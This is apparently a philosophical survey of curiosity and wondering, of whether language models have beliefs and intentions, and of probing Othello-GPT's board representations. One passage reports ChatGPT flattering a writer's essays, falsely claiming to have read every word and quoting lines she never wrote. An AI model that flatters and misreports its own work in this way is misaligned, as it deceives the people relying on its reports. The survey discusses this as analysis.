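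Friedman gives a harder case, in which anyone who learns what is in a box will die immediately. A person might be very curious about what is in the box and yet not want to know. Haziza answers that the person does want to know in one respect, just as someone on a diet wants chocolate, but has a stronger desire to stay alive. On his refined view, to be curious about a question is to have an intrinsic desire to come to know its answer, though other desires may outweigh it.

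A desire theory of wondering can't require that the desire to know be intrinsic. Eli may want to know whether the platform has changed only so that he can catch his train, but he is still wondering whether it has.

### What people are curious to do

Haziza's most original argument concerns a construction that philosophers had ignored, "curious to do something". It would be incoherent to say that Ann is curious to see her brother's new apartment but has no desire to see it. Being curious to do something therefore seems to be a way of wanting to do it.

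Haziza concludes that to be curious to do something is to want to do it in order to know something. Suppose Ann is curious to see Bob's new painting and goes to see it. A few days later she wants to see it again because she enjoyed it, but she is no longer curious to see it, since she now knows what it looks like. Similarly, "I'm curious to ask Ann for a ride home" sounds odd until we learn that the speaker wants to find out how Ann will react.

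He then considers being curious *to know*. Nobody can coherently say that Ann is curious to know who won an essay contest but isn't curious who won it, or the reverse. If the two are the same state, and being curious to know is a way of wanting to know, then curiosity is a desire to know.

Friedman's side could accept most of this evidence. Perhaps curiosity is an attitude to a question and causes a desire to do whatever would answer it. Inan (2016), in *Curiosity and Ignorance*, similarly says that strong enough curiosity causes a desire to know. "Ann is curious to see the painting" would then mean that she wants to see it because she is curious what it looks like. This would explain why she stops being curious to see it once she has seen it, and why people are not "curious to guess" who won, since guessing would leave the question open.

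The causal account has more trouble with weak curiosity. If curiosity merely causes the desire to know, it should sometimes be too weak to do so, and someone could then truthfully say "I'm curious why dogs bark, but I have no desire to know." Haziza finds this incoherent, and seems to be right. So curiosity probably never occurs without some desire to know, but it could still be a separate attitude to a question that always comes with that desire.

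The argument also doesn't extend to wondering, because nobody "wonders to see" a painting. Drucker notices a related difference. One can say "Satisfy my curiosity: what did she tell you?", but "Satisfy my wondering" is bad English. An answer ends wondering but can't satisfy it. Drucker takes this as a good reason to think that curiosity is a desire and wondering is not.

### Creatures that may have no concept of knowledge

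Friedman's best-known argument against treating wondering as a desire to know concerns animals and infants. A desire to know is a desire about one's own state of mind, so if wondering and curiosity were such desires, only creatures that could represent their own knowledge would have them. Yet very simple creatures seem to be curious, and it is doubtful that they can think about knowledge. Drucker, for example, says his dog seems to wonder where he has gone when he takes out the trash.

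Carruthers (2018) used the same argument to support the view that questioning is a basic attitude in human and animal minds. He pointed out that animals look closely at unfamiliar objects, sniff them and walk round to the other side, and that we would call a human who did this curious. Haziza replies that we would also say the human wanted to know what the object was. The behaviour therefore gives us no more reason to attribute curiosity to the animal than to attribute a desire to know.

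Haziza adds that a creature may not need a concept of knowledge to have such a desire. Both sides agree that a curious cat can somehow detect that it lacks knowledge of its surroundings, act to gain that knowledge, and stop once it has it. In Haziza's view, a creature that can detect whether a condition holds and can reliably bring it about can have mental states about that condition, whatever concepts it lacks. Teague defends the similar idea that an animal's desire is about knowing because the desire has the function of producing knowledge.

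In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers compares curiosity with hunger. Hunger has the function of getting an animal to consume nutrients, and it goes away once the animal has consumed them. But a hungry animal need not represent nutrients as its goal, since it may just want to eat the thing in front of it. Likewise, curiosity has the function of producing knowledge, and it ends once the animal has that knowledge, but the animal need not represent knowledge to be curious.

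The comparison is awkward for Haziza because a rat detects that it is short of nutrients and reliably acts to get some, so by his standard it can have a desire for nutrients as such. If a state's function is enough to give it its content, perhaps the rat does have this desire, and then the disagreement is partly over the word "desire". But the claim that nothing in the animal represents knowing is a hypothesis about its brain, not a dispute over a word.

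In his new theory, Carruthers also drops the view that curiosity has a question as its content, and explains it instead as an urge to investigate. Curiosity starts with a signal of ignorance, which arises when an animal cannot identify something or predict what will happen. For example, a chimpanzee who hears the dominant male threaten an adolescent predicts the winner at once and loses interest. If the second-ranking male threatens the dominant one, she can't predict the outcome, so she looks up to watch.

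According to Carruthers, the signal directly triggers impulses to attend, approach or sniff. The animal anticipates the results of these actions and finds them attractive, so it can weigh investigating against eating or running away. Learning is rewarding and weakens the signal, so the impulses fade.

Carruthers gives two main reasons for leaving questions out. The first is that representing a question requires general concepts such as *where* and *when*, which are more demanding than representations of particular places and times. The second is that questions seem to be either answered or unanswered, while a rat pup in a new maze learns its way around gradually and explores less as it learns.

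The second reason is weaker if a question is an issue in the sense of inquisitive semantics. The rat's issue could be the set of information states detailed enough for it to find its way, and it could approach such a state gradually. Carruthers considers a question of roughly this kind and doubts that bees or even rats could represent anything so complicated. But an observer could attribute the issue to the rat from what would end its exploring, without supposing that the rat has a symbol for it. Carruthers allows that curiosity may contain implicit questions in this sense, though he thinks that mentioning them explains nothing. Attributing them adds no further mechanism, but it identifies which information would end the exploring, which is useful for predicting the rat's exploration.

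Carruthers's theory allows curiosity to be very widespread. Monkeys and pigeons will give something up to find out whether a reward is coming, even when they cannot influence it, and on this theory they can do so out of curiosity without thinking about their own minds. Bees make exploratory flights around the hive before they begin to forage, and Carruthers thinks they might be curious too. But he says he knows of no evidence that the mechanisms in insects resemble those in mammals.

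Human infants look longer at events that violate their expectations, and they prefer to watch things that are neither too simple nor too complex. Carruthers regards this sustained looking as a simple form of curiosity. Children later learn to ask questions partly because asking has been rewarding. A parent reading aloud might say "What will little-bear do?" and turn the page. The child, already curious, finds out and comes to associate that form of words with rewarding discoveries. On this account, a child's first spoken questions need not express a prior thought whose content was a question.

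### Whether wondering is something one does

Drucker denies that wondering is an attitude at all. "Wondering whether bats evolved from mice" is a sensible reply to "What were you doing just now?", but "Wanting to know whether bats evolved from mice" or "Believing that bats evolved from mice" would be strange. Wondering also takes time, as thinking about something does, and a person can be too busy for it.

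People say things like "Since I was a kid, I've wondered whether there's a God." Drucker compares this with saying that someone smokes, which can be true while the person is asleep. He thinks the sentence about God would be false if the speaker had never had an episode of wondering about it.

Drucker uses an example to argue that the activity of wondering doesn't require a desire to know. A person who has mislaid their phone and wants to pass the time starts thinking about the etymology of the word "power". The "-er" ending suggests to them that it is Germanic, but then they think of the French word "pouvoir". They are wondering where the word comes from, but they don't care at all whether they find out.

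Drucker proposes that to wonder about a question is to consider enough of its possible answers, *as* answers to it, guided by mechanisms whose function is to improve one's beliefs about those answers. He compares these mechanisms to the ones that make a runner's gait efficient even if the runner has no interest in saving energy. Wondering stops once one is consciously certain of the full answer, if not before. On his account, gathering new evidence is often the next step after wondering but is not part of it.

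This departs from Friedman's view less than it seems to. Drucker thinks that anyone who wonders also *has a question*, and he describes having a question as the attitude that makes asking it sincere. A curious person has this attitude too.

Teague accepts that the person with no phone may not want to know the etymology. But he thinks they must want to improve their grasp of the question, since they compare the evidence and work out what would count for each answer. In his view, wondering always involves a desire at least for better understanding.

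Someone can have an active desire to know the answer to a question without wondering about it. In another of Teague's examples, Alice wants full marks in an algebra exam and has seen that the last problem is the hardest. She hurries through the earlier ones to leave time for it, deliberately not thinking about it. Her desire to know the answer to the last problem is active, because it explains why she is hurrying, but she is not wondering about the problem.

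Teague's main argument against Drucker is the case of the Socrates Pill. A friend slips you a pill that produces a voice in your head. The voice asks what justice is, suggests an answer, refutes it and suggests another. You consider one possible answer after another, guided by something designed to improve your beliefs about justice, so you seem to meet Drucker's conditions. Intuitively, though, you are only sitting through a lesson, not wondering what justice is. Teague says the missing element is the effort of coming up with possibilities yourself, which he explains by a desire to understand.

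The pill shows that Drucker's definition is too broad, but not that the missing element is a desire. The person with no phone comes up with possibilities without help, and boredom explains why they make the effort. Drucker compares such a person with someone who plays chess for five minutes to pass the time, certain that the game won't finish. The player chooses moves that would help them win, and we can explain this by their desire to play, without supposing that they also want to win. It would be simpler to amend Drucker's definition so that wonderers must generate at least some of the possibilities themselves.

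Teague says that if it occurs to you to ask what time it is and you immediately look at your watch, you never wondered what time it was. You had a desire to know and acted on it. Many people would say that you did wonder, if only for a moment, which suggests that "wonder" covers both the brief state in which a question arises and the longer activity of thinking it over.

### Chip, who never has to find anything out

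Friedman distinguishes curiosity from inquiry, which she regards as something people do. *The interrogative structure of inquiry* (Friedman, 2026) gives the example of walking to a library on a freezing day to see whether it has a certain book. Putting on gloves is preparation for the inquiry, and searching the shelves is its core. Someone who made the trip and then sat in the lobby would have conducted only a hollow inquiry. Friedman sees both searching the shelves and asking the librarian as ways of putting the question to a source that might answer it.

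In *The Examined Life*, a draft dated August 2026, Friedman (2026) invents a character named Chip to show what a life without inquiry would be like. Chip has a brain implant that always detects when he becomes curious about something and gives him knowledge of the answer a moment later. He wakes up in a hotel and wonders where he is. Anyone else would look around or search their memory, but Chip already knows. The same thing happens when he wonders about the time, the weather or where to have breakfast, so he is curious all day without ever inquiring into anything.

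Friedman uses the story to argue that inquiry is valuable in itself, because Chip's life seems worse than ours even though he may know far more. For that purpose she can stipulate that he is curious. The story therefore illustrates how curiosity and inquiry might occur separately, but it is not independent evidence that they can.

If we accept the story, it shows that a person can be curious without inquiring, but not that a person can be curious without any *tendency* to inquire. If the implant took ten minutes to work, Chip would presumably look around the hotel room in the meantime. If he just lay there and felt no urge to find out where he was, we would have reason to doubt that he was curious. In the original story, he can still have a tendency to inquire even though the implant removes his curiosity before he can act on it.

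The theories disagree about how quickly the implant could supply the answer if Chip is still to count as curious or wondering. Carruthers identifies curiosity with urges to investigate, so he would have to say that Chip was never curious if the answer arrived before any such urge had begun. Friedman could say that Chip was curious, provided that a question arose for him. Drucker and Teague would say that Chip never wonders even with the slower implant, because he gets the answer before he has considered any possibilities.

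Chip's case also shows how little one can infer from a lack of inquiry. Friedman compares him with a man, X, for whom no questions ever arise. On a walk to the shop, neither looks around to learn anything, though Chip is full of curiosity and X has none. An observer could still tell them apart by what they know. If the flat smelled of smoke, X would not check why, while Chip would know why at once and could leave.

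Inquiry may also occur without curiosity. Haziza describes someone who counts the stairs in a building only to win a cash prize. He says this person isn't curious. Friedman would disagree, since she uses "curiosity" for any state in which a question arises for someone, whatever the reason. *Intentions and Inquiry* (2025) takes the mental state central to inquiry to be an intention to answer a question, rather than curiosity or wonder. The person counting stairs has that intention, but Chip never needs to form one.

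### What each view requires of a wonderer

The views differ even on whether a wonderer must lack the answer. In the logic, a wonderer lacks it by definition. Friedman has instead defended the norm that people *ought* not to wonder about what they know, which allows that they sometimes do. Archer, in *Wondering about What You Know*, rejects the norm and argues that attitudes like wondering have other functions besides taking someone from ignorance to knowledge. Drucker requires that the wonderer not yet be consciously certain of the answer, but a person can know something without being certain of it. The table sets this requirement beside the others. Its entries for Haziza and Carruthers describe curiosity, the subject of their theories.

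| View | Question as content | Lack of an answer | Desire | Thought about one's own knowledge | Activity aimed at an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | Yes | Required by a norm | No | No | No |
| Haziza | Only as part of what one wants to know | Yes | Yes, to come to know | A desire about knowing, but no concept of knowledge | No |
| Teague | Yes | There must be something left to understand | Yes, at least to understand | A desire about understanding, but no concept of it | Yes, generating possible answers |
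| Drucker | Yes, one considers answers as answers to it | One must not be consciously certain | No | No | Yes, considering possible answers |
| Carruthers | No | A signal of ignorance | An urge to investigate | No | An urge towards it is enough |

None of these views requires a wonderer to have the concept of knowledge. Friedman's argument from simple creatures therefore counts only against a cruder desire theory that does require it, which Haziza and Teague do not hold. Evidence that would decide between Friedman and Haziza is harder to find. A cat that investigates a box until it knows what is inside might have an attitude to the question of what is in the box, or a desire to come to know what is in it, and it would stop at the same point either way.

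## A language model that coins a name: attributing attitudes from behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, a guessing game. The model had to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and state true facts about the person without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet supporting the third estate, had a part in the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, and presumably nobody had called him Marion Starlight before.

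In a second task, a model would draw a new picture out of keyboard characters, name the picture's parts and use those names to describe it. Lederman and Mahowald did not test this, but assumed from earlier work on computer-generated pictures that models could do it. This task would be the cleaner case because the parts would not exist until the model drew them.

They call this *novel reference* and offer it as evidence that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. The evidence is purely behavioural, since it consists of what the model wrote.

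### Why a new name troubles the library view

The psychologist Alison Gopnik regards language models as cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written. Lederman and Mahowald develop this idea into a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models have no beliefs or goals, and their words can only inherit meaning from human text. Photocopies inherit meaning in this way. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet, and so does the word on every copy, even one made by accident when a loose page blew into a faulty machine.

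Lederman and Mahowald think this view holds even though most of what a language model writes is not copied from anything. They imagine a program that takes the sentence "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and swaps the name for another one from its data. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false, but it is meaningful even if nobody has ever written it, because the program takes its words from human text and reliably preserves the structure of the original sentence. A program that picked words at random might also produce what looks like a sensible sentence, but only the individual words would be meaningful. A modern language model is more like the name-swapping program, because it reliably turns intelligible text into new intelligible text, and it would presumably produce gibberish if it were trained on gibberish.

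"Marion Starlight" does not fit this account. The model can inherit the meaning of "Reign of Terror" from human text, but if no human text uses "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, there is no earlier use from which the model could inherit that meaning.

A defender of the library view could look for other human intentions that give the new name its meaning. Perhaps the user intends it to stand for whoever best fits the description. Lederman and Mahowald reply with a model that receives random prompts, one of which happens to match theirs word for word. Nobody means anything by that prompt, yet the answer still seems to refer to Robespierre. Perhaps the developers' intentions are enough, just as a thermometer's maker gives meaning to readings that nobody has ever thought about. But two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and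 it would be odd if only the chatbot team's model could produce meaningful names. Lederman and Mahowald take most seriously the reply that readers supply the meaning, but they worry that a reader could understand a sentence that the wind had written in the sand just as well, even though that sentence means nothing.

One can also deny that meaning depends on the producer's intentions. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who accidentally sends a nurse the text "Don't forget the test at 4pm", which he wrote for his child. If the nurse carries out a test at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The words had their ordinary meaning, although the doctor did not intend to tell the nurse anything. They argue that a chatbot's sentences can likewise be meaningful, and even true, without any intention to communicate.

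A newly coined name is a hard case for this view, because no convention connects it to anyone yet. But perhaps the rules of the guessing game connect it to someone. If so, "Marion Starlight" can refer to Robespierre even though the model has no mind.

### From a name to an intention

Lederman and Mahowald's main argument starts from interpretationism, the view that a system has attitudes if attributing them explains its behaviour well enough. The argument does not depend on who is right about meaning. A simple explanation of what GPT-4 wrote is that it intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Anyone who accepts this can predict how the model would answer further questions about Starlight without knowing anything about the network. As with Dennett's thermometer and chess computer, the explanation must be better than its rivals, and its predictions must hold in a wide range of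 circumstances, including ones that never arise.

Lederman and Mahowald claim that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that language models have attitudes. They do not claim that interpretationism is true. Suppose someone's credence in interpretationism is 0.4. She thinks that if it is true, novel reference raises the probability that models have attitudes from 0.3 to 0.8, and that if it is false, the probability stays at 0.1. Her overall credence that models have attitudes then rises from (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.18 to (0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.1) = 0.38. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show the argument's limits. Even if the behaviour were conclusive for interpretationists, her overall credence would only reach 0.46.

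For an interpretationist, how strongly this behaviour supports attributing an intention depends on the rival explanations. GPT-4 might have produced an ordinary summary of Robespierre's life with another name in place of his, much as the name-swapping program would. This explains the description about as well as an intention does. It would be a weaker explanation if the model could also answer questions that no summary covers, such as what Starlight would have thought of Napoleon, or if it left out details that would identify Robespierre. Current models can probably do both, but the description of Starlight does not show this.

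It is also unclear when the model would have formed the intention. A standard language model computes each new word from the text so far. So if GPT-4 had already settled on Robespierre when it wrote "Marion Starlight", the text up to that point should lead to Robespierre nearly every time. One could test this by restarting the model from the name a hundred times. If it sometimes went on to describe Danton or Marie Antoinette, it had not chosen anybody when it introduced the name. The pamphlet gives some reason for suspicion, because the famous pamphlet about the third estate was the work of the Abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. (A model that writes private notes before answering could record its choice there.)

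Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions at all. Developers train chatbots with a reward model, which scores text according to what human raters prefer. The reward model might give higher scores to replies that begin with "Yes", whatever else they claimed. Forming an intention, by contrast, involves committing oneself to an outcome. This difference is a good reason not to assume that training produces communicative intentions, but it does not rule them out. A network could come to write highly rated text in many ways, and forming something like an intention might be one of them.

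### Continuing text and having beliefs

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) compares two conversations. Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, an imaginary chatbot built on a language model, and gets the same answer. It would be natural for her to say that both knew the answer.

Shanahan thinks "know" means something different in the two cases. Bob understands that Alice asked the question and what she wants to find out, and he could look at a map if she doubted him. The language model inside BOT receives a script in which a user talks to a knowledgeable assistant, and supplies words that are likely to come next. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. For example, "little" is a likely next word after "Twinkle, twinkle", although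 there is no corresponding fact to know.

This establishes that predicting words is not the same as knowing facts. It leaves open whether a system that predicts words can also know facts, and knowing facts might help it predict words. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) accuse many sceptics of moving without justification from "it is a text predictor" to "it is just a text predictor". They point out that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player.

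Shanahan's stronger argument is that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can update them appropriately in response to evidence from the world. A bare model, meaning the network without any surrounding software, cannot check its words against anything. It may contain the information that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but an encyclopedia also contains this information without believing it.

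That argument is about the bare model, but people usually talk to a larger system. Shanahan acknowledged in 2022 that talk of belief becomes more compelling when a system consults outside sources and corrects itself. He remained wary of attributing beliefs to models that take images as input. Such a model might report a dog because it has detected a kennel, which often appears in pictures of dogs.

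Some readers nevertheless took Shanahan to be saying that language models only predict text and therefore cannot have beliefs. He denied this in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). He was asking when we can properly use the word "belief" without caveats, and he thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as systems gain vision, tools such as web access, and real or virtual bodies. In his example, a person can check whether a pot is full of water and then change what she says about it, whereas a chatbot that only exchanges text with a user cannot.

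Many systems now have some of these abilities. When a coding assistant tries to open a file, gets an error and changes its plan, it has found something out by acting, though on a computer rather than in the physical world. By Shanahan's later standard, this is much better evidence of belief than the Marion Starlight game, in which GPT-4 did not need to check anything.

Shanahan and the interpretationists also disagree about what successful prediction shows. He accepts Alice's casual remark that BOT knew the answer as useful shorthand. Dennett, from whom he takes the idea of the intentional stance, would allow that the remark might be literally true.

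### Good evidence of representation, doubts about action

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat representing the world and being disposed to act as separate requirements for having beliefs and desires. They are confident that language models represent the world. They argue, mostly from experiments that look inside networks, that the models meet five of the conditions philosophers have proposed for representation. These conditions are that internal states carry information about the world, cause behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what they represent, and result from a selective process like evolution.

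One of their examples is a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which is arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new ones. After 10,000 passes through the training data, it had learned a general method and did well on new examples too. This shows that training can produce more than memorisation, but not whether a chatbot memorised a particular answer.

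Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about dispositions to act. They quote Robert Stalnaker's account of desire and belief. On this account, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. A system therefore cannot have beliefs without desires, and it has neither if its behaviour is too disorganised.

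When Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) first circulated their paper, much of their evidence of planning came from games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split some money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Mei and colleagues found that an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers if it had previously played the responder. Perhaps it had learned to consider the responder's point of view. But the result also fits the sceptical view that a model's behaviour depends heavily on the preceding text.

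The published version adds coding agents, which are better evidence. They break a task into steps, edit several files, run tests and try something else when the tests fail. It seems natural to say they do this because they have beliefs about the code and want to do what the user asked. Goldstein and Levinstein still hesitate, because the user sets the goal, the agent forgets everything between sessions, and its behaviour may come from competing influences, such as different stages of training and different instructions.

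The objection that a model's goals come from its users is weak, since employees often get their goals from someone else and still have them. Forgetting limits how long a belief can last, but a person with severe amnesia still has beliefs, and some assistants now keep notes between sessions. The patchwork is a more serious problem because it could make an agent's behaviour unstable. Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the greatest threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. If slightly rewording a question makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its behaviour as aimed at a goal.

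They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a different agent, so that one wants to win at chess while another wants to write a poem and has no interest in chess. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people without believing them all.

A conversation that Stone and Stojnić discuss seems to support the second reply. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg sent ChatGPT links to her essays. It praised them and claimed to have read every word, but it had not read them, and it quoted lines she had never written. A desire to please would explain the praise and the false claims. But almost any agreeable answer would fit that explanation, so we would also need to know what a model with this desire would not say.

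Chalmers suggests considering a model's beliefs one at a time. If a model gives the same wrong answer however a question is worded, that suggests a false belief. If its answer changes with the wording, it probably has no stable belief on that question, but it may still have stable beliefs on others. This approach seems sensible, and it lets researchers measure instability for each belief, as some later did when they tested how well attributed beliefs predict a model's choices. It leaves open whether the believer is the model, the conversation or the persona the model adopts.

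Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to find the question easier to settle than interpretationists. Behavioural evidence is more limited for language models than for humans, but researchers can inspect everything that happens inside the network.

### From answering a question to having a mind

Cappelen and Dever think we can reach a much stronger conclusion without looking inside the model. They start by observing that ChatGPT understands our questions and answers them. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it answers "Paris". If it attributes a book to John McDowell and a user points out that Gareth Evans wrote it, it acknowledges the mistake.

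They then link mental states to one another. Anything that understands questions in English knows what English words mean. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and anything that knows things believes them. Answering is an action, actions require intentions, and intentions require goals. Anything that can choose actions that achieve its goals and give answers that suit the questions can reason. Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, much like a human.

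The most obvious objection is to the first step. A calculator reliably gives the right answers to arithmetic questions, but few people would conclude that it has beliefs and goals. Someone like Shanahan could say that ChatGPT also "answers" only in this weaker sense. Cappelen and Dever deny that we are speaking loosely or pretending when we say that ChatGPT answers questions. They add that we learn a great deal about other people's minds simply by observing them, without having a theory of the mind or knowing what is going on in the brain.

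This is true, but we have much more experience of people, and we know that they are built like us. With ChatGPT, we have to ask what makes its answers different from a calculator's. The best reply is that ChatGPT can also accept corrections, give reasons, and plan a weekend in Paris. But an interpretationist would point to the same flexibility in its behaviour. So although Cappelen and Dever want to avoid relying on any theory of mind, it is not clear that their starting point gives them better evidence than Lederman and Mahowald have.

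They argue more convincingly that mistakes do not show the absence of a mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and adults remember events that never happened. A system can make such errors and still have beliefs, although if instability were widespread enough, it would be hard to say which beliefs the system has.

### Attributing less

The philosopher Keith Frankish more modestly attributes only a limited range of mental states to chatbots. He sees a chatbot as playing a conversational game. To explain what it writes, we need only suppose that it wants to make appropriate moves and has beliefs about which moves are appropriate. On this view, GPT-4 might believe that "executed during the Thermidorian Reaction" was a good thing to write about Marion Starlight without believing anything about Robespierre.

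This view is more attractive for a chatbot, since everything it does is a move in a conversation, than for a coding agent. A coding agent might delete a file because a test showed that nothing uses it. If we count the deletion as another move in the game, then the game includes acting on the world, and the agent would need beliefs about files to play it well.

A more sceptical argument rests on the norms of belief. Grace Helton argued in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* (2018) that someone who believes something ought to revise it in response to strong counter-evidence. Nobody can be obliged to do what they cannot do, so anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it. Goldstein and Levinstein consider applying this argument to language models, whose weights stop changing after training. If a model cannot revise what it learned in training, then by this argument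 it does not believe what it learned.

Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models also learn within a conversation. When a prompt gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi before asking for Marie Curie's, for instance, a model can learn from the first two what kind of answer to give. They conclude that Helton's argument is compatible with occurrent beliefs, even if models have no dispositional ones. This would be strange, because a model could then believe something a user told it a minute ago but have no lasting belief that Paris is the capital of France, which it has got right in millions of conversations. One could also question Helton's premises, since people with delusions seem to believe things they cannot give up.

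Others think that belief requires consciousness. One reason is that only private thoughts and feelings seem to distinguish someone like the silent Muscovite from a real supporter of Stalin. The usual objection is that people have beliefs while asleep. Defenders can reply that a sleeper's beliefs could become conscious, whereas those of an unconscious machine never could.

Cappelen and Dever leave consciousness out of their book because they consider it too difficult and doubt that the word refers to a single thing. *Deflating Deflationism*, a 2025 paper about attempts to debunk claims that language models have minds, describes their view as neutral on consciousness. But their conclusion that ChatGPT has beliefs is neutral only if belief does not require consciousness. Anyone who thinks belief does require consciousness has a reason to reject either their observation or one of the connections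 they draw from it.

According to Chalmers, Eric Schwitzgebel avoids this argument by introducing the term "belief*" for a modified notion of belief that sidesteps questions about consciousness. We can then ask whether GPT-4 believes* that Robespierre died by execution, and look for the answer in what it says and does. This lets people who disagree about whether real belief requires consciousness investigate the same facts, though it does not settle their disagreement.

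### Whether a new term settles the dispute

Chalmers's generalised propositional attitudes, which do not presuppose a mind, are a broader version of the same idea. Whether AI systems also have genuine mental states is a separate question, which researchers need not answer before attributing these attitudes.

Chalmers accepts that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better. But such a description may be too complicated for people to understand, may not explain why the system acted as it did, and can miss what different systems have in common. Two models with very different networks might both answer that Marion Starlight came from Arras, and we can explain both answers by saying that each was using the name for Robespierre. He also expects these attitudes to guide action in roughly the usual way, so that a system with a goal tends to do what it represents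 as achieving that goal.

This does settle the matter for some people who deny that GPT-4 has beliefs only because it is not conscious, since they can accept that it has generalised beliefs. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "belief", which Chalmers thinks is associated with several notions.

Other disagreements remain after the change of terminology. If a model's answers vary with the wording of a question, a generalised belief explains them no better than an ordinary belief would. Shanahan's question of whether a system can check what it says against the world also remains open. Millière and Buckner trace disputes about language models to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, and a new term will not resolve those either.

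The new term also supports fewer inferences. Cappelen and Dever can infer intentions from answering because they mean answering in the full sense. Someone who shows only that a model has a generalised belief would need further evidence to conclude that it can reason, make a promise or tell a lie.

### Attributing wondering

Most of these arguments do not mention wondering. Lederman and Mahowald argue only for beliefs, desires and intentions, and Goldstein and Levinstein ask only about those three. Shanahan mainly discusses knowledge and belief. Chalmers discusses a wider range of attitudes and allows some to have objects other than propositions. He could therefore include attitudes to questions, such as wondering, but he gives no examples of them.

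Cappelen and Dever claim that ChatGPT can wonder about things, but none of the connections in their argument leads to wondering. They present the argument as a scheme that one could extend to other mental states. The most natural extension would be that anything that asks questions wonders about them, but teachers and quizmasters often ask questions they already know the answers to.

An argument that models have desires might extend fairly easily to wondering if wondering is a kind of desire to know, but if it is a separate attitude to a question, we need separate evidence that models wonder. We could look for that evidence by reversing the guessing game, so that the user thinks of a historical person and the model asks questions. We could say that the model asks because it wonders who the person is, or because it wants to win. To tell these explanations apart, the user could declare the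 model the winner before it has found out who the person is. A model that only wanted to win would then have no reason to ask.

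## Board states and truth probes: decoding beliefs from a network's activity

We can't tell from GPT-4's description of Marion Starlight whether the model had already settled on Robespierre when it wrote the name. Researchers can sometimes answer such questions by examining a network's activations. They have done so most thoroughly with a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Everything this network could need to represent fits on a board of 64 squares, so researchers can check each square they decode against the actual board.

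In Othello, Black and White take turns placing a disc on the board. Each new disc must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. The disc on a square can change colour several times in a game, so working out its current colour from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

### A network that sees only lists of moves

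Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on the board except the four central ones, which are filled at the start. They gave the network no information that the words stood for squares, that the squares formed a grid or that there were two players. It learned from 20 million games in which the players chose at random among the legal moves, so the games contained no strategy to learn.

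On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, so the probe was not working out the board by itself from traces of the moves.

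To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues changed it. For example, if E6 was white, they gradually adjusted the activations until the probe classified it as black. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on activations from earlier in the game that still fit the old board. If N moves were legal on the altered board, they compared those moves with the network's N most probable predictions, and counted both the illegal moves among the predictions and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention.

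In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board. The network averaged 0.06 errors, against 2.59. I think this is the most impressive result in the study, because the network could not have learned the legal moves for those boards from examples.

### Mine and yours

The network encodes the board more simply than the flexible probes had suggested. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes to classify each square as the current player's ("mine"), the opponent's ("yours") or empty. These probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, while linear probes for black, white and empty never exceeded about 75%.

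The difference makes sense because whether a disc is black depends on both whether it is mine and whether I am playing Black. Black means "mine" on every other move and "yours" on the rest, and a weighted sum cannot account for that switch.

The new code also made interventions easier. Each square has a direction in activation space that corresponds to "mine", and adding some of it to the activations turns the opponent's disc into the current player's. Nanda and colleagues averaged 0.10 errors this way, against 2.72 with no intervention. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction, with 0.02 errors.

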